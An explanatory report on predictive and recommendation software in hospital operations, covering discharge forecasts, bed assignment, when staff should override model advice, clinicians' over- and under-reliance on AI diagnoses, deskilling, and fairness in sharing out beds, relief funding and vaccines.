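### Predicting discharges and suggesting beds

Researchers have published many papers on predicting when patients will leave the hospital. *A systematic literature review of predicting patient discharges* (Pahlevani, Taghavi and Vanberkel, 2024) covers 101 of them. Controlled trials of what happens when staff use such predictions are much harder to find.

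One of the larger projects covers seven hospitals in Connecticut with more than 2,400 beds. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes software that estimates each morning how likely each patient is to leave within 24 and 48 hours. Patients above a threshold are marked with a green alert. After three months of use, staff asked for more alerts even if more of them were wrong, in effect judging that missing a possible discharge was worse than the developers had assumed. The developers lowered the threshold. At the largest hospital, this raised the share of departures that the alert caught from 60% to 75% and reduced the share of alerts that were correct from 70% to 62%.

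Na and colleagues also compared the alerts with the expected discharge dates that doctors and nurses enter on their daily rounds. The table shows the results for departures within 48 hours at the largest hospital. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the others, assuming they all describe the same patients.

| Who predicts a departure | Share of predictions that were right | Share of departures predicted |
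|---|---|---|
| Care team | 50% | 68% |
| Alert | 62% | 75% |
| Both | 72% | about 55% |
| Either one | about 49% | 88% |

The team and the software often flagged different patients. A bed manager looking for every bed that might open could check the patients either one had flagged. She would find 88% of departures, instead of the 68% the team found alone, with about the same proportion of false leads. To promise someone a bed, she could rely more safely on the patients both had flagged.

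It is odd that software would predict discharges better than the people who decide on them. The dates that teams enter may be targets, or may be left over from the last round, so they may understate what the doctors knew. The comparison also used past records, and staff might predict differently if they could see the alert.

The developers report that the average stay fell by 0.67 days per patient after hospitals adopted the software. Some of the developers work for the hospital network or for a consulting company that worked on the project, so an independent check would be valuable. They also found that patients who left with a green alert were about three percentage points less likely to return within 30 days. This difference probably reflects better health, because the software rates healthier patients as more likely to leave. It does not show that a hospital could safely send patients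 home earlier.

The results in Connecticut differ from those at Mount Sinai, where adding triage nurses' predictions to a model did not improve it. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) combined the predictions by a simple vote that ignored how sure each nurse was. The combination was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the model alone. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues, in which nurses predicted admissions less accurately than a scoring tool overall but more accurately when they were confident. Cameron's team suggested using the tool and letting nurses overrule it when they felt sure.

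Other software suggests which bed a patient should have. Changi General Hospital in Singapore, which has more than 1,000 beds, introduced such an assistant in September 2020. According to *Developing and Evaluating an Automated Bed Assignment Algorithm in a Tertiary Hospital* (Oh, Ng and Zeng, 2023), it applies the hospital's own rules on infection, medical specialty, sex, class of room and urgency, and makes no predictions. It scores the possible matches between patients and free beds, and staff approve or reject each suggestion. In tests, it produced several suggestions in under ten seconds, while a person took three to five minutes to place one patient.

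The developers refined the algorithm over nine meetings, using 64 test scenarios, until staff agreed that it assigned beds as they would. Their agreement shows that the algorithm had captured the hospital's rules, but a bed manager's usual practice may not be the best one. The only evaluation after its introduction was a survey of the ten staff members who had used it for at least six months. Eight thought it reduced errors and five said it saved them time. All ten said they always consulted it before trying to assign a bed themselves. The survey did not cover how often they rejected its suggestions.

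### When overriding the advice helps

On 28 days, Hackensack's leaders could not find enough nurses to follow the advice. A hospital that counted such days as overrides would mistake a recruitment problem for distrust of the software. The leaders did override the advice when they called in more nurses than it recommended. Waits on shifts staffed more than 20% above the recommended number were not clearly different from waits on other shifts. The extra nurses may still have helped, since waits might have been longer without them if the leaders had correctly expected more patients.

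More detailed evidence comes from a retailer of car parts, whose software recommends which products each store should stock. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, a summary by the researchers who studied the company, reports that managers overrode about 48% of the software's recommendations for one type of product. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode a recommendation that they probably should have accepted, so only about 10% of decisions were useful overrides. In roughly another 10%, they accepted a recommendation that they might have improved. Managers therefore corrected about half of the software's mistakes, but made almost four of their own for each one they corrected.

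The managers' judgement was more valuable for new products, which had little sales history, and for products with unstable demand. Yet the odds that they would override the software were only 10% higher for a brand-new product than for a five-year-old one. Pressure from others also made their decisions worse. When managers overrode the software, they reduced the stock only 7% of the time for company-owned stores, but 37% of the time for independent stores, whose owners wanted to spend less. Many of the products they left out would probably have sold.

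A new disease resembles a new product, because the model has little history to learn from. Managers also face similar pressure in both settings. A head of surgery who wants to protect next week's operations has a reason to argue that the forecast is too high, just as the store owners had a reason to want less stock. The proportions probably differ, because the retailer could learn from sales at thousands of stores, while a hospital has few surges to learn from. A missing intensive-care bed also does far more harm than an unsold part, so a hospital might reasonably accept many unnecessary overrides that add beds to avoid one dangerous shortage.

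Atkinson and Saghafian (2023), in *Who should see the patient?*, studied a related kind of discretion at a children's hospital, with no algorithm involved. They surveyed medical experts on whether a generalist or a specialist should take charge of patients with each of 73 diagnoses, then compared the answers with the actual assignments in more than 4,700 hospital stays. Departing from the experts' preference shortened stays and lowered costs for well-defined conditions. For conditions that required a lot of patient contact, it reduced costs and harmful events but lengthened stays. For highly complex or resource-intensive conditions, it did harm or had no tangible benefit.

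This is a reason not to assume that staff should have the most freedom in the hardest cases. But the experts agreed completely on the right type of doctor in only 5.3% of the stays, so the standard was uncertain. The study also concerned who should treat a patient already in the hospital, which differs from deciding how many nurses an emergency department needs tomorrow.

The retail study is a more practical guide for that decision, because its managers did best when they knew something missing from the software's data. A nursing leader who calls in two extra nurses because a nursing home has just reported an outbreak has that kind of knowledge. If she calls them in because the department is full this morning, she may be counting the same patients twice, since the forecast already includes them.

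## When do people trust a model too much or too little?

Suppose software recommends how many nurses to have on duty and is right on 80 of 100 shifts. The manager follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Whenever she overrides a wrong recommendation, she chooses the right number instead.

| | She follows it | She overrides it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 76 correct decisions | 4 mistakes (under-reliance) | 80 |
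| Recommendation is wrong | 16 mistakes (possible over-reliance) | 4 correct decisions | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The manager agrees with the software on 92% of shifts. When she overrides it, she corrects four of its mistakes and makes four new ones, so she ends up with 80 correct decisions, the same number as if she had always followed it.

Under-reliance means rejecting a model's advice when it is right. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong and the person could have known. Appropriate reliance means following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones as far as the available information allows. Suppose a manager followed wrong recommendations on 16 of 100 shifts, and ten of those recommendations were wrong because of a bus crash that nobody could have foreseen. Only the other six were over-reliance, and even with perfect judgement the manager would have made 90 correct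 decisions.

This manager can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since she overrides 20% of the wrong recommendations and only 5% of the right ones. She still adds nothing, because right recommendations are four times as common. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $w$ the share of wrong ones she overrides and $r$ the share of right ones she overrides. She improves on the model only if $(1-p)\,w > p\,r$, which is the same as

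$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When a model that recommends one of two options is right 80% of the time, a manager can improve on it only if she is more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. When the model is right 95% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. Suppose she overrides 20% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. Over 100 shifts, she would make 65 correct decisions if the model were right on 60, and about 91 if it were right on 95. An outbreak can make a model much less accurate, so a manager whose overrides didn't help in an ordinary winter may start to improve on the model's decisions, provided she still notices its mistakes as often.

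### What clinicians did with faulty advice

Most experiments on reliance concern diagnosis or emergencies, not staffing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the model was right at first.

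| Who was right at first | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 | 17 |

The counts imply that the model was right in 87.5% of all 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done even better by always accepting its answer. They rejected correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer after receiving wrong advice 17 times. Under-reliance therefore caused more errors than over-reliance, despite the paper's title.

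The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong, physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who found an answer persuasive may have been more likely to judge that its sources supported it.

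A randomized trial from the summer of 2025 gives clearer evidence that wrong advice causes worse diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed version scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect the three sound cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to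 NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group without the model, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Some of the gap may be the lost benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include this comparison. Wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved unaided. The harm from wrong advice also depends on how the software presents it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, all 72 physicians received some flawed advice, and those who also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher.

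Morey, Rayo and Woods describe an experiment on remote monitoring in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rate their concern about ten past patients from 0 to 10. Participants saw vital signs and laboratory results, sometimes with a predicted chance of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, or both. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. The notes made little difference, even when they did not support the prediction. The researchers were surprised by how completely the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed everything else on the screen.

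Earlier research found that people sometimes trust models too much and sometimes too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access seem to have relied on the model too little, although they may also have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

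*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial from the same year by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed better with a model than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians working with the model still did not clearly outperform the model alone. The paper also cites 2026 reviews, which found that clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied widely. It also describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

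The largest drop in accuracy comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

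The effect may be weaker in everyday practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics. A computer did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians in chatbot-assisted consultations from those of other physicians. The physicians apparently did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but the result would be the same if they had ignored good advice.

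### Why people check less

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to: errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the software did not flag. The radiologists made errors of commission. A manager who sends nurses home because the software predicts no rise in workload risks an error of omission, especially with a model like Krauthammer's in Zürich, which missed most sudden increases.

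Parasuraman and Manzey explained both kinds of error in 2010 as problems of attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People have limited attention and tend to give it to tasks where no software is helping them. This is sensible up to a point. If a model is right on 95% of shifts and a check takes 20 minutes, a bed manager spends nearly seven hours on checks for each mistake she finds. But if an outbreak makes the model wrong on one shift in three, she spends only an hour per mistake, so she relies on the model too much if she still checks it as rarely as before.

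Effort affects both whether people look for errors and whether they fix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A nursing supervisor who would have asked for 14 nurses might see the software's recommendation of 10 and settle on 11. She would probably call this her own judgement, and a colleague might take it as independent support for the software's recommendation, even though she started from 10. Anchoring matters more for staffing than for many diagnoses because a manager can adjust a number slightly and believe she has corrected a bad recommendation while still following most of it.

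Fatigue probably makes people check less, since careful thought is harder late in a long shift. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. They may rely on it less because reading the advice also takes time. The same paper notes that less confident people tend to seek more advice, so a supervisor in her first week of night shifts may be more likely to defer to the model than a more experienced colleague.

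Fear of blame can make a manager follow advice she believes is wrong. Suppose she expects four times as much blame for a wrong override as for following a wrong recommendation. To minimize her expected blame, she should override only when she is more than 80% sure the software is wrong. But if the two mistakes harm patients equally, she should override whenever she is more than 50% sure, to minimize expected harm. A hospital can create this unequal blame unintentionally, for example by investigating shortages that follow an override more closely than shortages that follow the software's advice.

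### Losing trust after a visible mistake

People may also stop using a model after they see it fail, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It is especially likely with hospital forecasts because their errors are public and easy to remember, such as when a manager calls in ten nurses on their day off for patients who never come.

A single miss is weak evidence against a forecast. A perfectly calibrated 95% prediction interval still misses one week in 20 on average. Over a 20-week season, it has a 64% chance of missing at least once if the misses are independent. A manager who gave up on the forecast after its first miss would therefore abandon a perfectly calibrated one in most winters. But such a forecast would miss three weeks out of five only about once in a thousand times, so a manager who sees that many misses has good reason to stop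 relying on it. Misses also tend to come at turning points, so staff may lose trust in a forecast when they are watching it most closely.

False alarms wear down trust more gradually. Aaron Boussina helped develop software at the University of California San Diego to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. He told Fortune in *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) that false alarms can lead staff to ignore true ones. The software can return "I don't know" when a case is unlike anything in its data. A model that forecasts bed demand could do the same early in an outbreak of a new disease, but managers would still have to decide how many beds to open.

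### When an alert becomes an order

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, where a computer system flagged a new emergency patient for possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the department, to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

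The software had only estimated a risk, but the protocol and the charge nurse turned that estimate into an instruction, so Hart had to defy a colleague to act on what he could see. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. That is the hospital's policy, but Hart's account describes what happens when someone tries to exercise that judgement.

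Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it had not taken her patient's leukemia into account. Hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarizes a 2023 Wall Street Journal report. Such a rule can keep a nurse's mistake from delaying treatment for sepsis, which can kill within hours if untreated. But it also made following the alert easier than rejecting it, whether or not the alert was right, because only rejecting it required a physician's approval.

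Beebe also objected to the BioButton, a chest sensor that her hospital tried in 2023. She told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and often led to nothing useful, and that nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients before the device did. After about a year of use, UC Davis Health reached much the same conclusion, saying it did not adopt the device because the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

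Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Policy required bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser said that decisions remain with care teams and that it tests its systems rigorously. Even if half the alerts were false, that could be a good rate for a dangerous condition, so Mitchell's objection is strongest against the rule that staff must respond to every alert even when they are needed more urgently elsewhere.

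Evaluators found that a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, was substantially less accurate than its marketing claimed. Epic replied that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with the model and that a second version performs better. The AMA, the American physicians' association, describes a study that also supports sepsis alerts. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered nearly two hours sooner than other patients with sepsis. The researchers adjusted for severity, but clinicians may still have confirmed the most obvious cases first, and those patients might have received early treatment anyway.

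The nurses' stories are poor evidence of how often staff are right to object, because a reporter is more likely to hear about a nurse who was right to refuse than about one who delayed treatment by dismissing a true alert. The stories are better evidence of how an alert gains authority over staff. A surgeon could be in much the same position as Hart if a rule tied surgery to forecast occupancy and the surgeon knew that three patients were about to leave.

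### Skills that staff stop using

Staff can correct a model only while they can still do the task themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. After its introduction, the centers used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

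Before they began using the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, on days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of the software made the doctors less focused and less motivated when they had to work without it.

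Shorter examinations are another plausible explanation. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the doctors spent less time on each, they would have found fewer growths without any loss of skill. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) notes that the study lacks data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel, and warns that adjusting for differences between the patients may not have removed their effect. The detection rate in the later period was only 25.3% even with the software on, which also suggests that something other than unaided skill may have changed. The study gives good reason to look for skill loss but does not establish that it occurred.

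Marc Benoy, the chief nursing informatics officer at Summa Health in Ohio, raised a similar concern in Becker's Hospital Review (*Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care*). He thinks clinical judgement may erode gradually when nurses do not understand how software reaches its conclusions. In bed management, this could happen when software takes over a task entirely, as with the discharge estimates at UnityPoint. This saves time, but staff get less practice at making the estimates, and the hospital loses a second opinion to check the software against. The hospital might not notice either loss until the software fails.

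### People also misjudge free beds on their own

Managers without a model make systematic mistakes too. *Admission Control Biases in Hospital Unit Capacity Management* reports experiments in which physicians and online workers ran a simulated hospital unit, deciding whom to admit while patients arrived and left at random. In some versions, they had to take a small step, such as typing a password, to see how many beds were occupied. In those versions, the physicians made most of their decisions without checking and left more beds empty than they did when no extra step was required.

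They tended to underestimate the number of free beds when they noticed admissions more than discharges. Suppose a physician checks a 20-bed unit in the morning and sees 15 patients. By evening she has admitted four more and five have gone home, but she remembers only two of the discharges. She thinks 17 beds are occupied and three are free, when six are free. In a surge, she might turn away a patient for whom the unit has room.

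The experiments also showed that random errors can push occupancy in a predictable direction. If the best policy is to admit nearly everyone, most of a physician's random mistakes will be wrongful refusals, leaving the unit emptier than it should be. The unit will be too full when the best policy is to refuse most patients, because most of her mistakes will then be wrongful admissions. Assessing each patient's illness more carefully would not necessarily fix this, since the error lies in how she manages the unit's capacity.

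Given these results, a hospital should compare its software's flawed recommendations with the decisions a busy person would have made without them. But the first problem may have a much simpler remedy than a predictive model. A screen that always shows the number of free beds, without a password, would remove the obstacle. A model helps more with random error, because it gives the same advice whenever the circumstances are the same.

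### What carries over to staffing and beds

The exact effect sizes from the diagnostic experiments should not be applied to hospital operations. Researchers planted errors in half the cases in the Pakistan study, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the radiologist study were wrong. Participants worked mostly on written cases or images, knew that no real patient depended on them, and could not phone a colleague. A staffing model has its own error rate, and a nursing leader may know the department far better than a physician knows a patient described on half a page.

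The reasons people check advice less probably also apply to forecasts, and one of them may be stronger there. People defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A physician who doubts a diagnosis can examine the patient or order a test. A manager who doubts Monday's forecast of Friday's admissions can check whether it started from the right number of patients and included the nursing home outbreak reported that morning, but she can't test the rest until it is too late to act.

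She does have one advantage over the physicians, because she learns within days how many patients came. Over a winter she can find out that the software predicts too few patients on Mondays or misses the effect of school holidays. This feedback is less useful in outbreaks, because she sees few of them and her own decisions may have changed the numbers. Months of accurate forecasts in ordinary weeks may also build trust, as the ten correct mammograms did, just before conditions change.

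Staffing decisions also differ from most of the diagnostic experiments in that accepting the advice isn't always the easy option. A manager who accepts a recommendation to add no nurses has nothing to do, but one who accepts a recommendation to add six has to spend the afternoon on the phone. If people avoid extra effort, as they did in the labeling experiment, managers will tend to over-rely on recommendations that are too low and under-rely on recommendations to add staff. Both mistakes leave the hospital short of nurses, and neither shows up in an average rate of agreement.

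## What does fairness require in sharing out beds, staff and supplies?

Managers who follow an accurate forecast can still share out beds unfairly, because the forecast may predict recorded demand rather than need. Suppose a regional planner has the nurses and equipment to open 100 beds at two hospitals, and each hospital has 60 patients who need one. Hospital A tests and admits all of its patients. Hospital B tests fewer people and sends more of them home, so its records show demand for only 40 beds. A model trained on these records correctly predicts recorded demand of 60 and 40. If the planner divides the beds to match, Hospital A can treat everyone and Hospital B bears the whole shortage of 20 beds.

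Let $N_i$ be the number of patients who need a bed at hospital $i$, and let $r_i$ be the share of them who appear in its records. If the planner divides $S$ beds in proportion to recorded demand, the share of its need that hospital $i$ can meet is

$$\frac{S\,r_i}{\sum_j r_j N_j}$$

The denominator is total recorded demand, which is the same for every hospital, so the share of need that each hospital can meet depends only on how completely it records that need. Hospital A records all of its need and can meet 100% of it, while Hospital B records two-thirds and can meet 67%. A better forecast of the records would not close this gap. The next winter's records would understate Hospital B's need again, because it can't fill more than its 40 beds.

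However, low recorded demand sometimes means low need. If Hospital B really needs only 40 beds, an equal split leaves ten beds idle there while ten of Hospital A's patients go without. The planner could instead open 50 beds at Hospital A and 40 at Hospital B, and hold back the last ten until she knows where patients are waiting. Staff at Hospital B can help her decide, because they know whom they sent home, which isn't in the model's data.

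### Four standards that can conflict

People who call an allocation fair may have different standards in mind. One is that a model should predict about equally well for each group or site. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this equal performance and contrasts it with equal allocation, which requires distributing the resource itself proportionately. For beds, equal allocation would naturally mean meeting the same share of need at every hospital. A planner might instead give priority to the worst off, or put the beds where they would save the most lives.

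Making the model equally accurate for both hospitals doesn't determine how to divide the beds. If the planner corrects it so that it predicts a need for 60 beds at each hospital, she still has only 100. The table compares three ways to divide them, assuming that Hospital B's patients are worse off and that beds save ten lives per 100 patients at Hospital A. At Hospital B, where patients arrive later and sicker, beds might save only five per 100 because doctors can do less for them, or 15 because they are in greater danger.

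| Rule | Beds at A | Beds at B | Need met at A | Need met at B | Lives saved if a bed does less good at B | Lives saved if a bed does more good at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow recorded demand | 60 | 40 | 100% | 67% | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Meet equal shares of need | 50 | 50 | 83% | 83% | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Give priority to the worst off | 40 | 60 | 67% | 100% | 7.0 | 13.0 |

All three rules leave 20 patients without a bed, so a planner who only wanted to minimize the total shortage would have no reason to prefer one over another.

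If a bed does less good at Hospital B, the split that saves the most lives is the same one the incomplete records would produce. That would be hard to justify to Hospital B's patients if they arrived late because they couldn't get a test, since their earlier lack of care would be the reason they get less now. But giving them priority would save one fewer life. If a bed does more good at Hospital B, giving its patients priority also saves the most lives. The planner should therefore try to find out how much late-arriving patients benefit from a bed before she debates which principle matters more.

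Researchers disagree about how much equal accuracy matters. According to *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025), any difference in performance between groups deserves ethical scrutiny, even one that favors a disadvantaged group, although some differences matter more than others. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) defend using models that are more accurate for traditionally disadvantaged patients. Suppose a forecast is typically off by six beds at Hospital A and by two at Hospital B. The gap is a reason to improve Hospital A's forecast, since making Hospital B's worse would equalize the errors but help nobody.

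Unequal accuracy does more harm when the errors are all in the same direction. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025) gives the example of software that measures blood oxygen less accurately in people with darker skin. If its readings are too high, a model that uses them will underestimate the need for beds at hospitals that treat many of these patients.

### Predictions that favored people who already had more care

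At the end of 2017, data scientists began building a model to predict how long patients would stay in the University of Chicago's hospital system, according to The Living Library. The hospital wanted to identify patients likely to leave early and give them case managers, who would remove anything that might delay their discharge. Adding patients' zip codes to the clinical data made the predictions more accurate. But people from poor or predominantly African-American neighborhoods tended to stay longer, so the extra help would have gone to a mostly white and more affluent group.

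Marshall Chin, a professor of healthcare ethics at the university, tells the story in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, which he wrote with Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, also uses it as an example. By Chin's account, the data scientists noticed the problem themselves, apparently before the model had affected any patients. They had the authority to act, so they took the problem to the hospital's diversity and equity committee and then pushed for formal checks on future algorithms. A case manager who received a daily list of patients would have been much less likely to notice, because the list would not have shown her whom the model left out.

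The prediction was accurate, but the hospital planned to use it in a way that favored the wrong patients. It could instead have used the same model to send case managers to people with long predicted stays. Neither rule is certain to free the most beds. A patient who will leave tomorrow may lose half a day waiting for a ride, while another may wait four days for a nursing home place no matter what a case manager does. The hospital needed to know how many days a case manager would save for each patient, which the model didn't predict.

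*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that many health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and primary care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The researchers compared the software's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital.

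The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score where patients automatically qualified for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. For the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients' care. The researchers attribute this to barriers such as poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination. The software did not use race as an input, so removing race from a model does not ensure that it is fair. Replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill, would have raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

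Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the quantity each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each model.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
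| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of quantity nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although all three models were reasonably good at finding expensive and sick people.

The hospital asked doctors to consider every patient with a score in the top 45% for the program, and gave them background information from the patients' records. Of the patients who entered, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made this 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9%. The doctors therefore made only about a tenth of the possible correction, and even that difference could easily be due to chance. Eligibility rules also affected who entered, so the doctors may not have been free to correct more. Each doctor also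 saw only her own patients, while the pattern was found by comparing thousands of people.

Finding the problem took outside researchers with access to all the data, and the manufacturer confirmed it in records of 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the model to predict a combination of health and cost. This helped far more than the doctors' review, cutting the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

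### Relief money and vaccines

The US government used hospital revenue in a similar way when it distributed COVID-19 relief money in 2020. Nearly every hospital received 2% of its past net revenue, according to *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* (Buxbaum, 2025). A hospital with $300 million in revenue therefore received $6 million and one with $200 million received $4 million, even if they had the same number of COVID-19 patients.

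*Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (Kakani, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) compared relief funding with measures of need. The counties with the largest proportions of Black residents received $506 per resident, against $380 elsewhere, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). But they had more COVID-19 and weaker hospital finances than other counties with the same funding. In *Allocation of CARES Act Funding Across Hospitals*, Mullainathan (2020) explains that Black patients typically receive less treatment for a given diagnosis, so their hospitals earn less. The county study relied mainly on payments estimated from the funding formula, not actual payments, according to CNN's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests*.

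The Department of Health and Human Services told CNN that it based payments on revenue because the other methods it considered would have taken much longer. It distributed $62 billion in 40 days. This is a serious defense, since a hospital that can't pay its nurses in April can't wait until August for a fairer payment. Officials could also correct the formula, and by mid-July they had added $21 billion for hospitals with many COVID-19 cases and $13 billion for hospitals that served many poor patients and had low profits.

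The corrections also depended on records. One way for a hospital to qualify for the hard-hit hospital money was to report at least 100 COVID-19 cases by April 10, which was harder if it tested fewer people. *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* (Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) found that this money went disproportionately to hospitals that had been financially stronger before the pandemic, but also to those with the most cases. The American Hospital Association replied that larger hospitals received more because they treated more COVID-19 patients.

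Sharing out money more fairly also does not guarantee that care will be shared out more fairly. Buxbaum studied 555 hospitals, comparing those that narrowly qualified for the extra funds with those that narrowly missed out. Those that qualified had better finances, but he detected no change in their spending or services. Staff and equipment were sometimes unavailable at any price, so planners who want more beds at a poor hospital may have to send nurses as well as money.

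Stanford's hospitals made a different mistake in December 2020, when they allocated their first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Their list included only seven of their more than 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). The chief residents complained that it also included senior faculty who had worked from home since March. STAT's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* reports that people wrote the rules of the formula behind the list by hand, without machine learning.

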